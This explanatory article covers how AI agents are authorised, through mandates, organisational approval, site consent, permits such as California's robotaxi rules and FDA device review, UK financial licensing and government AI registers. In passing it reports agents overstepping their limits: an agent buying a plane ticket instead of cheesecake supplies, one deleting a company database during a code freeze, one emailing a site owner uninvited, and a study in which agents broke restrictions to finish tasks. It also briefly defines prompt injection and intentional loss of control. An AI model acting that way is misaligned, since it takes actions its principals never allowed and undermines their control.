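# Authorised and unauthorised AI agents: permits, registers, delegated authority and what happens outside them

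## What it means for an AI agent to be authorised

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools or other software, with limited step-by-step human direction. A chatbot can write an itinerary for a trip, while an agent can also search the fares, fill in the passenger's details and pay. An agent's actions affect other people's money, data and computers, so up to four parties may have a say in whether it can act: the state, the organisation where it runs, the person who set the task, and the owner of the website where the agent carries it out. Permission from one does not count as permission from the others.

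### Agents, principals and operators

Researchers do not agree on what makes a system an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 deployed products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* without choosing a definition. They included a system only if it could work with little oversight, break a broad objective into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle instructions that leave details open. The practical threshold was at least three tool calls without human help. A tool call is a request the model sends to other software, for instance to edit a file or make a payment. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms for automating business tasks, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. The other five, including Perplexity's Comet, worked mainly through a browser or the user's own device.

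The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can stop it. Someone who runs an agent on her own laptop to sort her mail is both. In a firm the roles are often separate, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives them different layers of authority, with the human user at the top and the operator below. The operator chooses the model and tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials (digital proofs of identity or authority that the agent presents). The two can conflict, as when a user asks for something the operator's policy forbids, or an operator offers tools that a particular user has no right to use.

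"Principal" is a term from the law of agency, which covers people acting for others. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Software cannot give that second agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about language models, which have no legal personality, and predicts that courts will treat the system as an instrument of whoever deployed it and hold the deployer bound by its actions.

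The remedies do not fully carry over to AI agents either. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent authorised to spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so a person involved in the arrangement has to bear the loss.

### Four permissions and one test

Four kinds of permission can bear on what an agent does.

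- Legal permission comes from the state, where the law requires it, and allows someone to offer or use the system.
- Organisational approval is a firm's or public body's own decision that an agent may run in its systems.
- A mandate is the authority that a principal delegates to an agent, with its limits of task, money, data and time.
- Access consent is permission from the owner of the website or system on which the agent acts.

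The mandate is the hardest of these to interpret, because nobody writes down everything it covers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the usual legal division between authority that a principal confers expressly and authority that is implied. If a customer asks an agent to arrange a delivery without naming a delivery company, the choice of company falls within the agent's implied authority. Such gaps are harder to fill when the agent is software. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. They treat the purchase as an agent exceeding its user's wishes, though a shopper during an egg shortage might have accepted the price.

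An action is fully authorised if and only if every permission it requires covers the agent, the action and the time at which the agent performs it. A broad permission from one party cannot make up for another party's refusal to give a required one. Permissions that are not required do not affect whether the action is authorised. For example, where the law requires no approval for a kind of agent, an agent of that kind can be fully authorised without one.

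Each of the three elements sets a separate condition. "This agent" means that a mandate for one agent does not automatically extend to a second agent that the first asks for help. "This action" reflects Surapani and colleagues' argument that a system should decide authorisation at every tool call, since a broad credential issued at the start proves little about any later request. They distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which settles whether the asker may take a particular action, so an agent can pass the first check and still fail the second.

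Whether an agent is authorised at a given moment can depend on more than an expiry date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that track what an agent has already done, how much of a shared limit remains and which grants someone has since withdrawn. Delegation can also be conditional. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of authority that holds only while the region is the EU, and also describes group delegation, which is valid only if several principals all approve.

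### An airline ticket

Suppose an employee has to be in Madrid on Thursday. She asks her employer's booking agent to buy a return ticket for at most €300. The trip is for the firm's business and is charged to the firm's card, so the employer is the principal and the employee passes on part of its authority. The employer also runs the agent, which makes it the operator.

Legal permission matters only if the law where the firm does business requires approval before anyone offers or uses a system of this kind. Organisational approval exists if the firm has cleared the agent to book travel with access to the calendar and the company card; that approval would not cover running the payroll. The mandate, which expires on Thursday, allows the agent to spend up to €300 on this trip and to give her name and passport number only to the airline. Access consent depends on the airline. If its terms let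 agents look up fares but allow only people to buy tickets, the agent's search is fully authorised but its purchase is not, even though the agent, the employer and the task are the same.

Small changes to the example change which permission is at fault. At €340 the purchase exceeds the mandate, unless a manager whom the firm allows to approve higher fares has approved this one. If the employee cancels the trip at noon and the agent pays at 12:05, the only fault is the timing. If the agent buys two one-way tickets at €200 each, each payment is within the limit but the total is not, and only a check that adds the two payments together will catch the second.

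US courts have already considered a case in which an AI agent had its users' mandate but allegedly lacked the website's consent to access. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity's Comet, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as Courthouse News reported. An appeal court vacated the order in August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking statute. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place in September. The court did not find that Amazon had consented, and it left open claims over breach of Amazon's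 terms of service.

An unauthorised purchase may still bind the principal. Under the American Law Institute's definition of apparent authority, a third party can rely on an agent's power to act if it reasonably believes the agent has that power and the belief traces back to something the principal said or did. A court that applied this rule to software could hold the employer to the €340 ticket, because the employer gave the agent the card to shop with. The airline's position would be clearer if it could check the agent's mandate. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for third parties to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent and to check whom it acts for and what it may do.

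### The system and its act

Approval of a system and permission for one of its acts are separate matters, and any combination of the two can occur.

| | Permitted act | Unpermitted act |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved system** | The firm's booking agent buys the €280 ticket that the employee asked for, from an airline that accepts agents. | The same agent buys a €900 business-class seat against a limit of €300. |
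| **Unapproved system** | An employee installs an agent on her work laptop without telling anyone, and it compares fares on a public site that accepts agents. | That agent uploads the firm's customer list to an outside service, which the firm forbids to everyone. |

The columns classify the act as if an approved system had performed it. The fare comparison in the lower row fails the full test only because the firm never approved the agent. An agent in that row is a shadow agent, meaning one that runs inside an organisation without the organisation's approval. Buying the €900 seat is an out-of-scope action, meaning one that an approved agent takes beyond its mandate or its access consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats another example, in which a user asks an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys a plane ticket to Japan.

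Removing every shadow agent from a firm does not stop an authorised agent from exceeding its permissions, for example by booking a business-class seat it was not allowed to book. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) attribute this problem to the models, which can produce different outputs from the same input. They argue that verifying what an agent is with a credential does not guarantee what the agent will do next.

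### Unauthorised, illegal, unsafe and rogue

People use these four words for the same incidents, but one can easily apply without the others. An employee who runs a fare-comparison agent against company policy is using an unauthorised agent, but breaching office policy is not normally an offence. A principal can also authorise an agent to do something criminal. The mandate is real, but the act is still illegal because, as Riedl and Desai write, "the principal's authority never supersedes the law."

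Authorisation also doesn't determine whether an agent is safe. In TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, the managing director of e-Residency, Estonia's digital-identity programme for foreigners, argues that it would be reckless to give an assistant your passport, bank card and office keys just to book a flight, however trustworthy the assistant. Each of those permissions would still be valid. Likewise, an agent with access to a whole customer database can send a mistaken invoice to thousands of people while acting within the permissions its owner gave it. An agent that nobody approved may pose little risk if it only reads public timetables.

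"Rogue" has the least settled meaning of the four terms. *Sapien* (2026) defines a rogue action as an inappropriate tool call that diverges from the user's intent. An attacker can cause one by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection), but it can also happen without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) instead defines a rogue state as the proposal or execution of a prohibited action. Writing on catastrophic risk often uses "rogue" to mean something close to what *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls adversarial loss of control, where an advanced system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. News coverage uses the word even more loosely. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware ran a headline about a coding platform going "rogue" when its agent deleted a company's database during a code freeze.

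These definitions classify the same event differently. If a user tells an agent to download files that the operator has put off limits, and the agent does so, the second definition applies but the first does not, because the agent followed the user's intent. If a filter blocks the download, no unauthorised action takes place, but the second definition still counts the agent as being in a rogue state because it proposed the action. Neither case need involve an attempt to escape control. Naming the missing permission is usually more informative than calling the agent rogue.

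### Four hard cases

**A harmless agent that nobody approved.** Suppose an employee sets up an agent to summarise public rail timetables, the law requires no permission for it, and the websites accept agents. The agent still lacks organisational approval. Less obviously, its mandate is also in doubt. The employee is herself an agent of her employer in the legal sense, and the American Law Institute allows an agent to appoint a subagent only if she has authority to do so. Whether she may delegate part of her work to software is at least a similar question. Neither problem would arise if she ran the same agent at home for her own holiday.

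**An approved agent that breaks a rule to finish its task** may have exceeded its mandate, or may lack access consent if the rule belongs to a website. The case looks milder than it is because the goal is legitimate and the system is approved. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) ran controlled experiments on agents with legitimate, solvable tasks. It found substantial violations when the restrictions on the agent had degraded and an unsafe action was also available. Neither condition was enough alone. The study concludes that designers have to preserve an agent's restrictions as carefully as its goals.

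Whether an agent was authorised is fairly easy to decide when the principal expressly prohibited what it did, and harder when the principal never mentioned the method it used. *Sapien* cites a browsing agent that got a "not found" result in a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent him unsolicited emails. Nobody seems to have told it not to, so the dispute is over implied authority and how much initiative a person who asks for a search can reasonably expect.

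**An agent whose principal has died or dissolved.** The mandate may have covered this agent and this action but ended before the agent acted. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Older law was harsher. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, the court held an act void because the principal had died first, although the other party did not know. Under the Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney bind the principal's successors if the agent did not actually know of the death.

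Notice and knowledge are hard to apply to software. An agent might process an email about the funeral and keep making bookings as before, and it is unclear whether that would count as notice or knowledge. The Institute's text is stricter for companies. The agent's authority ends when the company ceases to exist or begins a process that will end it, whether or not the agent has notice, unless other law provides differently. Any organisational approval from that company is then also in doubt. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an extreme case in which an agent on a blockchain pays for its own computing from its own wallet. Nothing on the blockchain records the owner's death, so the agent keeps trading and may become an ownerless agent, meaning that no identifiable person can be held responsible for it.

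**An agent changed by a model update after approval.** The supplier replaces the agent's underlying model overnight, but its name, credentials and spending limit stay the same. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent built on it, the running instance and the authority that a person has delegated. The update changes the trained model but not the delegated authority. Organisational approval is the permission most in doubt, because it depends on whether the firm approved the product or only the version it tested. Legal permission is also in doubt where the state grants it for a specific version.

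Whether an agent's mandate should survive a change of model is more arguable. The head of e-Residency holds that it should, since suppliers will keep upgrading and replacing models while customers see little more than a new version number. Agency law gives a reason for caution, because authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. When the agent is software, someone else has to draw that conclusion, most likely the operator, who may not have heard about the update.

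## Permits and licences that AI systems already need

Few laws require permission for an AI agent simply because it is an agent. In most places, the employer in the Madrid example could run its booking agent without the state's permission, because buying an employee's plane ticket is not a licensed activity. An agent needs legal permission when it does something the state already controls, such as driving on a public road or arranging a loan.

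### Four legal instruments

Legal controls differ in how much an authority has to check before an activity starts. The main instruments, from mildest to strictest, are notification, registration, certification and prior approval.

| Instrument | Who must act | What the authority checks beforehand | Does silence count as consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | The provider or operator tells the authority what it does or plans to do. | Usually only that the notice is complete. | Yes, either at once or after a fixed waiting period. |
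| **Registration** | The provider or operator enters itself or its system in a record. | That the entry is complete and, in some schemes, that the applicant meets basic conditions. | Only if the law lets people operate before they appear in the record. |
| **Certification** | An assessor, who may be the manufacturer itself, states that the system meets a standard. | Often only whether the assessor is competent. | The question rarely arises, because the assessor has to issue a statement. |
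| **Prior approval** | The applicant submits evidence and waits for a licence. | The evidence itself. | Normally no. |

Real schemes can be milder or stricter than their place in this order suggests. Registration is a formality unless unregistered systems are barred from operating. The EU and China both keep registers of AI systems. Certification is fairly mild when manufacturers certify themselves. American carmakers, for example, declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a model before it goes on sale.

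The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices through premarket notification. Despite its name, this is a form of prior approval, because the manufacturer cannot sell the device until the agency agrees. But a manufacturer that applies to test a risky experimental device on patients can begin the study if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days and an ethics board has approved it.

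### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to manufacturers for running autonomous vehicles on public roads. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, a manufacturer starts by testing with a safety driver, moves on to driverless testing, and can then apply for commercial deployment. A company running a robotaxi service must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the DMV's 2026 rules did not change.

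Manufacturers must provide more evidence at each stage. Before any testing, a manufacturer has traditionally had to show that it trains its test drivers and could pay $5 million in damages. Under the rules the DMV finalised in April 2026, it then has to complete 50,000 miles of testing for each level of driverless permission, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For heavy trucks, which the state had previously excluded, the figure is 500,000 miles. The rules also put more weight on what Covington (2026) calls a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the conditions in which it will run.

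Miles driven do not show how a vehicle will behave in a situation its designers never expected. The best-known example is the suspension of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company.

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. During its investigation, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

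On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the event as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, so it moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later wrote that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. It said the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the complete recording on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that the staff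 had not pointed out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the permission it had given Cruise for driverless passenger service on the same day. The DMV left Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver in force. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations across the United States, and it later recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

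The staged permits let the DMV withdraw permission for driverless operation without banning the cars from the road. The case also showed that a regulator that depends on the permit holder for evidence may take days to find out what happened, while the cars keep running.

The 2026 rules give authorities more options short of suspension. The DMV can now impose targeted restrictions on a manufacturer's operations. In August 2023, it had asked Cruise to reduce its fleet and relied on the company to agree. Local emergency officials can order driverless vehicles out of an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Manufacturers must also provide a two-way communication link with a response time of 30 seconds. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

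Traffic law was also written on the assumption that every car has a driver. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car that had made an illegal U-turn, but state law did not let them issue a ticket because nobody was at the wheel. Officers can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. From 2028, a separate state law will let local authorities penalise companies whose vehicles obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The maximum penalty is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

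A robotaxi may also depend on remote staff. Sidley notes that remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence. The DMV had originally proposed requiring a permit for both.

There is a dispute over whether California should issue some of these permits at all. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks. The Teamsters union has sued the DMV over the regulations.

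### Medical devices and prescriptions

The FDA authorises products for particular uses. With some exceptions, software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same model may therefore need authorisation in one product but not in another.

Most AI medical devices reach the market through premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can submit a De Novo request to the FDA. The agency then decides whether controls such as testing and labelling requirements can provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually rests on clinical studies.

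The FDA's 2018 De Novo authorisation of IDx-DR shows what the agency can require of a system that reaches a conclusion without a doctor. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary-care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. The authorisation covered only that decision in adults with diabetes, and did not permit IDx-DR to look for other eye diseases.

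Software changes more often than most medical equipment, and a significant change to a device can require a new submission to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application, describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may still need a new review.

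FDA authorisation does not allow a device to practise medicine. In the United States, the states decide who can prescribe, and they ordinarily license people. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial that makes an exception by letting an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI products, and it signed one with Doctronic, a health-technology company, for this trial.

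The terms limited the system to renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. They excluded injections and controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for attention deficit disorder. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class with less supervision. The trial resembled California's vehicle permits, which also reduce human supervision once a system has a record.

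Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that the AI's treatment plan had matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals, where the danger is often that a patient's condition has changed since the original prescription. Agreement with clinicians also doesn't establish that the treatment was right. It would be more useful to know how often the reviewing doctors overruled a renewal and whether patients came to harm.

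Utah could relax only its own rules, so if federal law treats Doctronic's software as a medical device, the state's agreement cannot replace the FDA's authorisation.

### Financial services in the UK

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who carries on a listed financial activity in the UK as a business needs authorisation or an exemption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of nearly 45,000 firms, but its *Our perimeter* explains that Government and Parliament control the list. The list has no entry for AI agents, and the FCA has said that it does not plan extra regulations for AI.

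On 24 November 2026 the FCA explained how it would apply existing law to AI agents. Whether a provider needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, and a company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. According to The Paypers, the activities that may require authorisation include payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions (invitations to take up a financial product). The FCA was most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

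Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on the same day. Muse connects to a user's email, calendar and shopping accounts, and can then compare products, chase refunds and buy things. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that every purchase needs the user's approval. For some other tasks, users can let Muse act without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts.

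Those approvals define the mandate but don't determine whether Meta needs a licence, just as a customer's agreement to a loan doesn't remove a human broker's need to be licensed.

Meta reduced the licensing problem for Muse in the UK by leaving out a function it offers in the United States, where Muse can use people's bank balances, investment holdings and mortgage information to give personalised financial guidance (Cyprus Mail, *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services*, 2026). Meta wants to connect Muse to UK banks, but says it will do so only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

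What remains may still include activities on the FCA's list. Meta advertises Muse's help with renewing car insurance, and arranging insurance for other people is a regulated activity in the UK. A company that only gives a customer and an insurer a way to communicate is not carrying out that activity. An agent that compares quotes and completes the insurer's form arguably does more, but whether this counts as arranging insurance would depend on the details, including Meta's commercial relationship with the insurer. The FCA did not name any company in its statement.

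The FCA also offers a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test a product under its supervision. According to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, told WIRED that Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse there. He said that planning such a test normally takes weeks or months and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta replied that it had "engaged constructively" with the relevant regulators.

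Days before the launch, another agent had used the sandbox to order nine small pizzas for a real customer. It paid through Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer, with limits on each transaction and on monthly spending. Meta could launch without such a test because the sandbox offers optional help.

Other UK regulators also examined Muse without licensing it. Discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, led Meta to change its terms. The CMA's chief executive told LBC that the regulator now needed to examine how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the ICO. Neither consumer law nor data protection law generally requires a company to get approval before releasing a product. The nearest equivalent to approval is that an organisation must consult the ICO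 before processing personal data if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce.

### An agent that drifts into arranging credit

Activity-based licensing works best when a product's function stays the same. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that first explains household spending and later recommends credit products or helps people apply for them. The assistant's provider may have become a credit broker, depending on how the new function works.

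Suppose a start-up releases such an agent in January. At first it only explains bank statements that the user uploads. The company then issues four updates:

- In March, the agent connects directly to the user's bank account.
- In June, it starts commenting on the user's debts.
- In September, it recommends a particular lender's loan and sends the user to the application page.
- In December, it fills in the application and submits it.

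The March update probably needs permission even though it doesn't involve borrowing. Collecting information from someone's payment accounts and presenting it to them is an account information service, which UK payments law regulates. A company that provides no other payment service can register with the FCA instead of seeking full authorisation, but it must do so before it starts.

June is harder to judge. A general explanation that overdrafts often cost more than loans is unlikely to require authorisation, but if the agent tells this user how to clear this overdraft, it may be giving debt counselling, which is a separate regulated activity. The difference could depend on how the model words its answer, and the start-up may not have written that wording.

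The company needs permission for credit broking by September at the latest, if it operates as a business and no exemption applies. UK law treats introducing a prospective borrower to a lender as broking, so the company cannot wait until the agent submits an application. If it waits until December, when the agent takes its most visibly autonomous step, it may have been acting unlawfully for three months. The recommendation may also be a financial promotion, which an unauthorised company generally cannot issue unless an authorised one approves it.

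A general-purpose agent may start doing work that requires permission without any update. If it can already browse the web and complete forms, a user can ask it on the first day to find a cheap loan and apply. The provider could argue that the user is borrowing with the help of a tool, and that the company is not in the business of broking. That argument is weaker if the provider advertises the function or earns commission from lenders. A provider that wants certainty would have to block loan applications or obtain permission before any user asks for a loan.

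Some critics think that general-purpose AI systems already carry out regulated financial activities without permission. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett challenges the FCA's position that people who consult these systems are not receiving regulated financial advice. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes a shift from occasional financial decisions by people to services that run continuously and act on delegated authority. If general-purpose agents do more of this work, it will matter more whether they need the same permission as an adviser or broker.

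### Who has to notice the change

UK regulators make the provider mainly responsible for noticing which legal requirements apply to its product. On 16 November 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. It said that companies should identify and meet the applicable requirements before launch, then check later product changes against them. The start-up in the example should therefore have reviewed its legal position before each of the four updates.

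The FCA's statement of 24 November recognised that some products may need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it as they evolve. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises an earlier joint statement in which the regulators said that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". So a provider could not excuse itself by saying that the agent had started recommending loans on its own initiative.

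The Legal 500 suggests that companies look again at an agent when it gains a new source of data or loses a step at which a person confirmed its actions, even if its overall purpose stays the same. Such a change can raise questions for more than one regulator. For instance, giving an agent access to an email inbox exposes personal information about people who have written to the user but never agreed to use the service. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, writes that companies must be able to show how they comply with data protection law on an ongoing basis. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

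A bank that offered the start-up's agent to its customers would have duties too. The FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. But the bank might not know an update was coming, because software contracts often let the supplier change a service at will. The Legal 500 recommends that contracts specify which changes require notice, testing or the customer's approval, and who can suspend a feature. It gives the example of a retailer that is happy for an agent to check order status but wants to assess a feature that requests refunds separately.

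The FCA may be among the last to learn of the September update. It has said that it will assess agentic services as they change, and it can intervene when a company provides a regulated service without authorisation. But the FCA's *Perimeter report* notes that it generally has no powers over an unauthorised firm whose activities need no authorisation. In January the start-up is such a firm and has no licence to amend, so nothing obliges it to send the FCA its product plans. By contrast, a medical-device manufacturer with an authorised change control plan has already told the FDA which updates to expect. The FCA would learn of the start-up's update only if the start-up told it, someone complained or its own staff happened to test the agent.

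## Government registers of AI systems and agents

A register would reduce some of this guesswork for a regulator. If the start-up had to officially register its agent and amend the entry with every update, the FCA could read about the loan recommendations in September without waiting for a complaint. Several governments keep or plan AI registers, but few of these would include the start-up's agent.

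How much a register can do depends on what it contains, who makes the entries, whether operating without an entry is unlawful, who can read the record, and what happens when someone removes an entry. The contents matter most for AI agents, because a government can require an entry at any of several steps. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a customer then starts an agent with its own task and spending limit.

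The table compares five official schemes with an academic design from Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026), starting with registers of companies and ending with registers of agents.

| Register | What it contains | Who makes the entry | Is operating without an entry unlawful? | Who can read it | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Developers of the most powerful models | The developer | The developer must register. Users of its models have no such duty. | State regulators receive the entry. | Nothing directly to an agent, which has no entry of its own. |
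| **EU database** | High-risk AI systems, and systems whose providers claim an exemption | The provider. Public bodies also enter their own use. | Yes, for the systems that the AI Act covers, once the duties apply. | Anyone, apart from a restricted section for policing, migration and borders. | The entry shows a withdrawal or recall, but a separate decision takes the system off the market. |
| **China, filing system** | Generative AI services for the public | The provider | Yes, for services that could influence public opinion. | Anyone can read the list of services. The test documents stay with the authorities. | The provider can no longer lawfully offer a covered service. |
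| **China, planned agent platforms** | Agents, with their identities and capabilities | Not settled | Not settled | People could search for agents and look up their developers. | Not settled |
| **Estonia, agent code** (bill) | A code that links a person to an agent | The person | No | Online services could check whose agent is acting. | Services could no longer recognise the agent, which could keep running. |
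| **Werbach's proposal** | Agents, in three tiers | Whoever wants the benefits of registration | No | Not tied to a single authority, because the record would use a blockchain. | Presumably the loss of the legal protections that came with registration. |

### New York registers the developer

New York's RAISE Act applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must register from November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (both 2026).

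Few companies meet those thresholds, so the register will be short and easy to check. State officials can use it to identify the companies bound by the Act's other duties, which include reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours. But it doesn't cover products that other firms build. If a travel company in Buffalo builds a booking agent on a registered developer's model, the travel company does not register. If it uses a small open model that anyone can download, the model's developer may not be registered either.

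### The EU registers high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of most kinds of high-risk AI system to register themselves and the system in a database run by the European Commission before putting the system on the market. The entry describes what the system is for, what data it uses and roughly how it works. It also shows which countries the system is available in and whether it is still on sale. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, register with national authorities instead.

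A public body such as a city council that wants to use a high-risk system must also record that use, and it must not use a system that it finds missing from the database. Private firms have no equivalent duty, so a job applicant could look up a recruitment system in the database and read what it is meant to do, but could not find out which private employers use it.

The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose. The listed purposes include choosing between job applicants, marking exams, judging whether a person is creditworthy and deciding who receives public benefits. A provider can conclude that its system is used in one of these areas but poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts application forms into a standard layout. The provider is then exempt from most of the duties but still has to register.

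In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing that last requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the burden on companies. This would have left the public with no record of which providers had exempted themselves. The Council and the European Parliament kept the requirement in the final text.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. Registration has little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that make a system high-risk also start to apply then.

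Someone also has to check the entries, and not every member state is ready to do so. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the Commission criticised Estonia for being slow to set up national supervision of the AI Act. Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, replied that the country could take the necessary decisions early in the next parliament's term and that she would prefer a single EU authority.

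Even with full enforcement, the database would contain few of the agents that people use every day. The booking agent in the Madrid example buys travel, which is not on the list. Sorting email, comparing phone tariffs and writing code are not on it either. A general-purpose assistant can do work that is on the list, but its provider can describe its intended purpose as general office help and tell customers not to use it for anything high-risk.

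The duty to register may then pass to the customer. An employer that sets a general office agent to rank job applicants has changed the system's intended purpose, and under the Act the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have the provider's duties, and fines for breaching those can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A personnel manager can make this change by typing one sentence into the agent, and the firm's lawyers may not hear about it.

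The EU keeps a separate list of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for "systemic risk", and the Commission publishes the names. Neither this list nor the EU's record of high-risk systems covers individual agents, such as the one the personnel manager set to work.

### China files services before they launch

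China has a large compulsory register. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system and interprets that condition broadly, so it covers ordinary chatbots.

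In practice, "filing" is close to prior approval, although the name suggests a notification. The provider tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office, which reviews them before the CAC makes the final decision. Under technical requirements published in 2024, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers in at least 90% of a sample. It must also show that the service refuses questions it should not answer. An app that only connects to someone else's filed model needs only a lighter registration with the provincial office.

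The CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps at the end of 2024. A year later the number of filed services had passed 700. The regulator publishes the names, and an app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so users can check whether the service is on the list. Authorities also act against services that launch without filing.

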